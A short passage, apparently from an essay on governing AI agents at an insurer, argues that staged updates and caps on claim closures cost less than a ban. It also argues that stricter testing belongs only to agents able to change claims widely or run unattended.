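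Organisations also lose less from these precautions than from a ban. Trying an update on ten agents first delays it by a week for the others, and a cap on closures takes up some employees' time. With either precaution, each person still keeps most of the two hours a week that the agent saves them.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the same precautions to every agent. An agent that reads one weekly folder and writes a list of missing documents can't close a claim or stop a payment, and if it fails, staff can check the documents by hand. The insurer could approve that agent by weighing the ordinary risks of leaks and mistakes. The insurer needs the $10 million test for agents that can change claims in every office, run through the weekend or do work that nobody else is ready to take over.
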